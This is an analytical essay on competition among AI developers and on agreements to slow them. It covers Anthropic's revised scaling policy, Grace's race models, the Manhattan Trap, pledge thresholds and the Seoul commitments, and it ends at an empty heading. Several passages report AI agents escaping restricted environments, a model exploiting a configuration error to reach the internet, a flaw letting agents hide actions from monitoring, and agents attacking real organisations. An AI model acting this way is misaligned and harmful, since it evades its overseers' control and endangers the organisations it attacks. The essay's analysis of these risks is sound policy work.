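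Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers its strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

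Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, says that a voluntary pause was never a central aim. The main aims, he says, were to push companies to develop safeguards, try out rules that governments could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He thinks rigid promises can work against these aims. If admitting that a model is dangerous would force the company to stop, its staff have a reason to argue that the model is not dangerous. He also expects that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist in the present political climate. He does not rule out such a pause, but says he cannot specify in advance when it would be right.

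He sees no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that development would slow just as much. So some of what the company calls impossible would be possible if it were willing to fall behind its competitors.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn much more attention than admitting the danger in a published report. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They point out that Anthropic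 kept its existing safeguards and that its new risk reports also cover some models it uses only internally. However, the company still largely judges its own progress.

Critics see the change as evidence that competition weakened the promise. Many people had understood the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. The critics argue that if the company can rewrite a promise before keeping it requires a sacrifice, it never really made one. Some also reject the idea that a developer can be careful by nature. They argue that a company stops being careful if it matches a reckless rival's pace.

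The timing partly supports the critics. By Anthropic's own account, no rival had yet forced the choice, so it gave up the promise because of competition it only expected. Karnofsky says the old policy was already distorting the company's work and that he would have liked to replace it sooner. He and the critics could both be right, because a badly designed rule can still be the one thing that would have stopped a company at the critical moment.

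### Costs that companies have accepted

Anthropic has also taken precautions that had drawbacks for the company. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It did so on its own, without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold for requiring them. Karnofsky says that the work involved many departments, and that the safeguards' classifiers for dangerous answers sometimes blocked harmless requests and annoyed customers. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without the policy.

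These precautions survived competition, and some spread. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and that some companies have since introduced comparable classifiers. As in the experiment, one competitor's caution may have encouraged others to be cautious. Some developers also accepted delays in the autumn of 2026, after their agents broke into real organisations.

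The safeguards of 2025 are weaker evidence of lasting caution than they may seem, because they were affordable. Anthropic says that it could put them in place at reasonable cost and that this may not be true at higher levels. A company that was careful only when this cost little would have done the same, as would one that cared deeply about safety but saw no point in ruining itself for a small reduction in risk. Better evidence would be a developer giving up a valuable lead when no rival did likewise and no scandal had forced it to.

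Until there is such a case, the break-even condition has to allow for the chance that caution fails. Let h be the chance that the careful developer, if it is first, has dropped its precautions under pressure and is as risky as its rival. The condition becomes

(p − p₀) × (1 − h) × (qR − qC) > a

In the original example, keeping pace was worthwhile if the added competition raised the risk by less than eight percentage points. That limit falls to four points if h is 50% and to two if h is 75%. People who relied in 2023 on Anthropic's promise to pause should probably raise their estimate of h because of version 3.0, but those who never believed it would pause have little reason to change theirs.

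## What a careful developer's participation does to the race

Even a developer that stays careful under pressure can raise the total risk if its presence makes everyone else hurry. Premise 1 of the argument for keeping pace (someone will build the system soon anyway) and premise 4 (taking part adds less risk than it removes) both depend on how rivals respond when a careful developer joins or leaves the race.

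A leader that withdraws can delay advanced AI by as much as its lead. Any withdrawal may also make the remaining developers work more slowly, because they have one competitor fewer to worry about and fewer results to copy. Suppose the system is T months away at the present speed, and the withdrawal slows the other developers by a fraction f. The delay from this slowdown is then

T × f / (1 − f)

If a system is three years away, a 10% slowdown delays it by four months and a 5% slowdown by about two. A small effect on everyone's speed can therefore matter as much as a lead of several months. But if the developer's money and staff move to its rivals, f could be close to zero.

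### Joining a race on thin ice

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made the case against racing in a December 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, and a shorter 2023 article for Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. In a classic arms race, two countries keep spending more on weapons. Neither gains an advantage, but neither dares to stop because the other would then win. Grace argues that with AI, the winner may be the AI, so those who rush could lose.

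She compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully. But one of them reasons that Bob might sprint, and that because a more careful person could sprint more safely than Bob, it is best to sprint first. Even if this person is right about Bob, sprinting may make the ice more likely to break.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 20% if developer B works alone and 40% if developer A joins in, because both then hurry. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, A values its own success at 1, B's success at 1 − e, where e is A's enmity, and disaster at 0. A's expected value is 0.8 × (1 − e) if it stays out and 0.6 × (1 − e/2) if it joins with an even chance of winning. Joining therefore makes A worse off if e is below 0.4.

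| A's enmity | A stays out | A joins with an even chance | A joins and is certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If A's enmity is below 0.25, it does better to stay out even if it would be certain to win. Between 0.25 and 0.4, it should join only if its chances of winning are better than even. Above 0.4, an even chance is enough. The calculation treats A and B as equally careful. A safer A would have more reason to join, as in the break-even condition.

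Grace's essay includes simple models of this kind, in which each developer divides its effort between safety and capability, and some of its safety work also protects the other. Whether it was better to speed up or slow down depended on assumptions that could plausibly go either way. In *Time* she adds that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the researchers and investors involved may care a great deal. A company can therefore have high enmity towards a rival whose victory would hardly matter to the public.

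The essay also challenges premise 1 directly. People have held back from technologies they could have pursued, such as human cloning. In the 1970s, biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on precautions. These examples are encouraging, but neither technology promised profits close to what investors expect from AI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, in July 2026 about 40% of the stock market depended on the story of AI's success.

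### The Manhattan Trap

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development. They acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that states face a different and more hopeful problem.

Katzke and Futerman examine the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before a rival does. Supporters of such a race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman agree, but add that rival governments would understand this too. A government that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the rival's project before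 it is finished, so the race could lead to a war between great powers. Rushing would also make losing control of the AI more likely. Even if the United States won and kept control of the system, courts and elections might no longer be able to check the power it gave the government.

On these assumptions, a country is better off if both sides hold back than if it races and wins. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. The table gives one country's payoffs, with invented numbers.

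| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

Let r be the country's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 4r + (1 − r) and racing is worth 3r + 2(1 − r), so holding back is better if r is above one half. A declared project to win a decisive lead would lower the rival's estimate of the chance that the country will hold back, and so give the rival a reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the 4 and the 3 are swapped and racing is better at any value of r, so reassurance alone gives neither side a reason to hold back.

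Which dilemma a government faces depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Leaders who are confident they can survive the race to superintelligence and control it would prefer winning to mutual restraint. The argument applies less directly to companies because they have no armies, although a government might attack a company's data centres if it saw the models in them as weapons.

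### The bomb that Germany was not building

The paper takes its name from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb, after Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that such a weapon might be possible. In 1942 the German army gave up hope of having a bomb in time for the war, and German research continued only on a small scale. Allied investigators learned this in November 1944 from papers captured in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project had more than 100,000 workers, and it continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test and three months before the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

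Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project's laboratory at Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. He seems to have been the only scientist who resigned on moral grounds. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he explains that he joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He also recalls hearing the project's director, General Leslie Groves, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Some of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers.

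The scientists had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939, even though premise 1 turned out to be false for them. By late 1944 they could have known it was false, but the project had acquired other purposes. The project also helped a different rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design to the Soviets, who tested a close copy in 1949.

A careful AI developer can be fairly sure that its rivals are racing, because they sell their models to the public. Szilard had weaker evidence about his rivals. But the developer cannot tell from its rivals' products whether they would slow down if it did.

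### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founders started from something close to premises 1 and 2. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk also distrusted Google, and says its co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting human interests first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

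OpenAI, whose founders had wanted to keep Google from developing advanced AI first, almost certainly made the field move faster. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. By 2021 Google also had a conversational model, LaMDA, but it was reluctant to release it to the public. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", according to The New York Times, and within five months the company had announced its own chatbot and decided to merge its two AI laboratories. Another company might have started the same rush a little later, so OpenAI may have sped up the field by months rather than years.

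OpenAI's safety work contributed to the rush too. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' behaviour, partly to make AI follow human intentions. The method also made ChatGPT helpful enough to attract millions of users.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, largely over how seriously to take safety. Several of them had helped write OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. That finding gave every company with enough money a reason to build larger models.

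At first Anthropic tried not to add to the pressure. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. After ChatGPT came out, withholding Claude no longer kept the technology from the public, and Anthropic released it in March 2023. A year later, Anthropic's best model outscored OpenAI's on many published tests.

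By October 2026 Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had access to the company's internal data and staff (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

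Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He is probably right that publishing the details would have sped up rivals, but some of what a leading company knows will reach them anyway through departing staff and its products.

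Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all distrusted an existing developer, and each time they added another company at or near the frontier.

### Evidence for the "Race to the Top"

Amodei answers the acceleration objection by arguing that a careful company also raises standards at other companies. Some evidence supports him. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies.

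Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, though. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the same idea in 2023, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Companies also copy one another's exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI added one for cases where a rival acts recklessly, much like the one Anthropic had added the previous October.

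The clearest case of imitation came in September 2026. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Less than a week later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also cited posts on the subject by Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. In the White House accord at the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (Musk's merged company) and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That wording does not require the companies to give the auditor anything like an employee's access.

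Carrying out the promises took longer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of what Altman pledged on 12 September. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks none of the companies has kept the full promise, because they all have trade secrets to protect.

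Altman made his promise so quickly that OpenAI probably wouldn't have made it that day without Anthropic. But OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, so it had its own reasons to invite outsiders in. The risk OpenAI poses also falls only if it acts on what the evaluators find. The open letter asks that companies neither own the evaluators nor pay them according to their findings, and that evaluators keep full editorial control. Even then, the evaluators NPR interviewed doubt that tests can predict how AI systems will behave in the real world.

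Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues more bluntly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example draws others into racing for superintelligence as well as for better safety practices. Since a company can set an example from second place, he sees little reason to accept the extra speed.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. For example, it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and by his account probably lost much of a several-month lead. The delay presumably reduced the pressure on rivals for a while, at least from products they could see. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest, but says that at other times it doesn't.

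### How large the leads are

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Public test scores fit this estimate. In November, Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* gave the following scores on an index that combines several benchmarks.

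| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 50 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 34 |

The order at the top may already have been out of date, because Anthropic released two stronger models on the same day as Google's and claimed to lead on most benchmarks. Public scores also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

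The gap between closed and open-weight models is similar to the gap between American and Chinese ones, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the eight-month gap CAISI estimated in the spring measures both. Axios reported in July that open-weight models were catching up. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, believes that Chinese companies have since begun to fall behind because OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, so where it works, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers.

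The three leading companies are so close together that if one stopped, another would probably catch up to where it would have been soon after. Premise 1 is therefore fairly strong for any one company acting alone, unless its absence would also slow the others. It is much weaker for the three together, because if Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all stopped, the next developers would need perhaps several months to a year just to reach the present frontier, and they would have no stronger model to learn from.

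### The pauses and delays of autumn 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company says it fixed these flaws before resuming training.

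So even 11 days improved safety somewhat, although they did not make OpenAI's systems secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

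OpenAI said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September. OpenAI's rivals did not stop when it did, but this is not evidence that they rushed to exploit the 11-day pause, because neither company could have developed its model in response to it.

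Google introduced three more Gemini 4 models in November, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said one of them showed "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward", and that the company was strengthening its safeguards at the same time. Meta and xAI had also released new models by then.

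The evidence from China is thinner. One sentence in *גוגל מורידה את הכפפות*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, says that Alibaba and DeepSeek responded to Google's releases by speeding up their own models. If that is right, they were reacting to a rival's advance, as the acceleration objection predicts, and not to OpenAI's pause.

Anthropic's delay is longer and less visible. The company had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but has postponed this stage, the most expensive in building a model, until January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims are to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if necessary. Six weeks is about half of a three-month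 lead over an American rival, but at most a quarter of the lead he describes over Chinese companies.

Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on safety, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei accepts that it will make up for some of the lost time.

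Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when the model is ready for training. Anthropic also kept releasing products on schedule. But its share prospectus of 26 October had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. The post, though otherwise scathing about the announcement, therefore concludes that Anthropic did postpone something.

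Dearnaley defends Anthropic's decision not to stop altogether, arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only a 60% chance when a rival does. His comparison leaves out any effect Anthropic has on its rivals' speed, and the events of the autumn don't show how large that effect is. To measure it, outsiders would need to know what Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies had planned to do anyway. Six weeks is also too short for a rival to raise money or hire staff in response, and a delay in pretraining won't affect Anthropic's products until 2027.

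The events of the autumn suggest that a company can stop training for a week or two without dropping out of the leading group. OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by late November, according to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026). A developer that wants to keep pace therefore has some time for precautions. A delay of many months would better test what happens when a developer cedes the lead, because outsiders could see whether rivals also slowed down and whether they kept the safety practices they had copied.

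## Why equal pledges toward a common threshold fail

A company that will not slow down alone may still agree to slow down with its rivals. The simplest agreement would work like the collective-risk game. Each developer would promise some months of delay, and the agreement would succeed if the promises added up to a target. Such a pledge-and-threshold agreement suits carbon dioxide, but AI developers could reach the target and still raise the risk.

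### One total, different results

In an example with illustrative numbers, three developers, A, B and C, would finish their systems at months 24, 26 and 28. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if A is first, 20% if B is first and 40% if C is first. Only the first system matters, as in the rule X = x_w. The target is six months of delay.

| Who delays | A finishes | B finishes | C finishes | First developer | Risk |
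|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 26 | 28 | A | 10% |
| A by six months | 30 | 26 | 28 | B | 20% |
| C by six months | 24 | 26 | 34 | A | 10% |
| Each by two months | 26 | 28 | 30 | A | 10% |

In a collective-risk game, the delays in each of the last three rows would be equally successful, since they add up to six months. But if A delays alone, B overtakes it and the risk doubles. If C delays alone, neither the risk nor the date of the first system changes, because C was already going to finish last. If each waits two months, A is still first and the world has two more months to prepare.

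In symbols, if developer i would finish at time tᵢ and delays by dᵢ, then

first developer w = the one with the smallest tᵢ + dᵢ

risk = q_w

The sum of the delays appears in neither line.

A's delay postpones the first system by two months. But to make up for the higher risk, B would have to use those two months to halve its own risk, from 20% to 10%.

Equal shares are not the best way to divide the six months either. If A delays by 3.5 months, B by 2.5 and C not at all, A finishes at month 27.5, just ahead of C at 28 and B at 28.5. The risk is still 10%, but the world gains 3.5 months instead of two.

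C's six-month delay can be very useful if the main danger is misuse by outsiders, even when it would be useless against another danger. Such misuse is close to a weakest-link problem, so if C's model is the most poorly guarded, the delay keeps it out of criminals' hands until month 34.

A month of restraint also may not delay the system by a month. Lotz reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial". But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). He adds that his model probably understates this effect slightly.

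Anthropic has also pledged to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that keeping this up as AI took over Anthropic's research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Both estimates are very uncertain. But under an agreement that added up weeks, the six-week pledge would count three times as much as the 14-day one, even though the 14-day one may have a far larger effect.

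### A developer outside the agreement

Now suppose that A and B agree to slow down by the same amount and C refuses to join. A's lead over C is four months, so A stays first only if the joint delay is shorter than that. With a joint delay of 3.5 months, A finishes first at month 27.5 and the risk is 10%. If they extend the delay to six months, C finishes first at month 28, only half a month later, and the risk rises to 40%.

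In the collective-risk game, paying in more than the target wastes money but does no other harm. With advanced AI, too much restraint can be worse than none. Carbon leakage usually undoes only part of a country's effort, while C's refusal undoes all the benefit of delaying beyond four months and adds to the danger.

A and B would also have to guess when C will finish. If C is equally likely to finish at any time between months 26 and 30, a joint delay of up to two months is safe. Each further month raises the chance that C is first by 25 percentage points, and therefore the risk by 7.5 points. A four-month delay brings the risk to 25%. To make up for a third month of delay, A would have to use the extra time to eliminate its own risk.

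In the Magdeburg experiment, uncertainty about the threshold led players to contribute less than was best for the group. Uncertainty about C's date gives A and B a good reason to hold back less, even if they care only about the common interest.

For American companies, the outsider is usually China. Amodei told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that opponents of AI legislation who cite China are "absolutely correct" that it would jump ahead if America slowed down. If the American lead is no more than the 6 to 12 months he estimates, American companies could safely delay together for no longer than that unless China slowed down too.

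Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then go as slowly as possible without losing to it. In the example, that fallback keeps A and B just inside the limit.

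Unlike countries that cut emissions, A and B cannot make up for an absent party by doing more, because a longer delay would put C first. If C joined and all three delayed by the same amount, A would stay first however long they waited. C's participation could therefore be very valuable, even though a delay by C alone achieves nothing.

### Who volunteers

A developer that expects to lose gives up little by promising to wait. C can offer to wait six months, get credit for acting responsibly, and finish last, as it would have anyway. A developer that fears the technology may also volunteer, but if it is the leader and nobody follows, a more dangerous rival takes the lead. B and C have the most to gain from staying out of the pledge while A waits. If they also think the danger is small, as Karnofsky believes many developers do, they will see little reason to join.

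An agreement that accepts volunteers until the total reaches the target can therefore attract the wrong mix. If A offers four months, C offers two and B offers nothing, the target of six is met. B then finishes first at month 26, followed by A at month 28 and C at month 30. The risk is 20%, compared with 10% without the agreement.

Leading companies do sometimes act voluntarily and get others to follow, as Anthropic did with outside evaluators. But working with evaluators need not slow a company down much, whereas a long delay could make it lose its lead.

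### Trading and common thresholds

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each owe two months of delay and can trade it as firms trade emission permits. If B and C pay A to take over their shares, A waits six months, B develops advanced AI first, and the risk doubles. The total delay is unchanged and all three developers may be happy with the deal, but the public is worse off.

A would demand a lot in exchange for giving up first place. Even so, a careful developer that can use extra time for safety work loses less by waiting than one that sees no need for such work. Other things being equal, trading would therefore delay the more careful developers and let the less careful ones go faster.

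Permits for computing power would have a similar problem. A government could cap the total used to train AI and let companies trade the permits, but trading would not make computing power any safer in the hands of a careless company. In principle, the government could require four permits from C for every one it required from A for the same amount of computing power, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how careful a developer will be.

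Common capability thresholds fail for a related reason. Suppose risk rises in proportion to a system's capability, by one percentage point per unit for A, two for B and four for C, and the public will accept a risk of 5%.

| Developer | Capability at which the risk reaches 5% | Risk at a common threshold of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.5% |
| B | 2.5 | 5% |
| C | 1.25 | 10% |

A common threshold of 2.5 is right for B, but it stops A at half the risk the public would accept and lets C go on to twice that risk. Raising the threshold to suit A would let C reach a 20% risk, while lowering it to suit C would stop A at 1.25%.

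Regulators often measure training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, because it is easier to check than capability. Some experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) liked that outsiders can verify it, while others warned that companies could game compute thresholds and that the thresholds could soon become ineffective. The experts widely agreed that training compute is too imperfect a proxy for risk to determine by itself whether a system is acceptable.

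Amodei's November proposal tries to account for differences in safety. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This could let A continue while stopping C at the same capability. But somebody would have to decide whether each company's improvements were good enough, and Lifland expects disputes over those decisions because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

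### The Seoul commitments

The best-known common agreement among developers is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates.

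DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were not among the original signatories to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to an update to the document.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company measured the risks of its models and which risks it considered intolerable. The companies also promised that, in the most extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds.

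All the signatories made the same promise, but each set its own thresholds, so the agreement could restrain the careful ones most. A cautious company that chose a strict threshold would have to stop early, while a careless one could choose a lax threshold and carry on.

Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked at the time for thresholds to be "interoperable", so that they would protect everyone. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) shows that the companies' frameworks still differed in late 2025. Google DeepMind said it had identified its capability levels through "ongoing analysis" but gave no details. OpenAI did not explain how it had defined its thresholds. Meta's thresholds depended partly on whether a model could uniquely enable a catastrophe. Read literally, Meta's rule could become less strict when a rival released an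 equally dangerous model, because Meta's model would no longer be unique.

By 2026 the signatories had kept their promises unevenly. Seven of the nine companies in that year's AI Safety Index had signed at Seoul, but their grades for safety frameworks ranged from Anthropic's B- to Mistral's F. Z.ai scored no higher than Alibaba, and Mistral no higher than DeepSeek, although neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was an original signatory. The grades measure quality, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke its promise, but they do suggest that signing is, by itself, weak evidence of how carefully a company works.

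The promise to stop has fared worse. The British announcement mentioned no exception for when a rival is reckless, but OpenAI later gave itself one, and Anthropic has withdrawn its own commitment to pause. Still, outsiders would find it hard to prove a breach, because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

An earlier agreement had already shown that a voluntary promise might achieve little. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British government said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary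 commitments were enough.

### Who counts as careful

An agreement could require more of careless developers and less of careful ones, but the parties would first have to agree on which developers are careful, and each tends to name itself. Anthropic, for example, writes in a paper on how competition between America and China might look in 2028 that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in developing and deploying AI.

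The reaction to Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), shows how difficult this is. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He also repeated his call to deny China advanced chips, and hoped that this and related measures would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

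In the three-developer example, the two parts of this plan work well together. If export controls delay C by six months, C finishes at month 34, and A and B can safely delay by just under ten months instead of four. But C has no reason to welcome an agreement that calls for its cooperation while others try to hold it back.

Chinese officials and commentators made much the same objection. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy analyst, called the essay contradictory because Amodei wanted to slow China down while accepting that slowing AI worldwide would require its cooperation, according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei was trying to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors.

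According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), China's foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". That weekend, a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

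Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, observes that China's commerce ministry responded to a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. President Trump, however, attacked calls to slow down as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. Chinese state media also have an interest in opposing export controls. But Xiang's objection does not depend on who makes it, because a country is unlikely to join an agreement it believes is meant to keep it behind.

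Independent tests might settle part of the dispute, but CAISI's tests come from an American government agency, so China would be unlikely to accept them as a neutral basis for a treaty.

Even a developer that everyone considered careful might not be the right one to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the industry regulating itself, though he grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

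Karpf uses outside evaluators as an example. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because governments require them. He expects evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them to eventually apply for jobs at the company they evaluate, and those who earn as much to depend on people who have invested heavily in it.

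Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection. He now wants mandatory testing and a government with the power to block dangerous models. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power. He sees many problems with it, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. However, the government might favour its own country's companies, so a domestic regulator would not settle the dispute between America and China.

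### The case for equal rules

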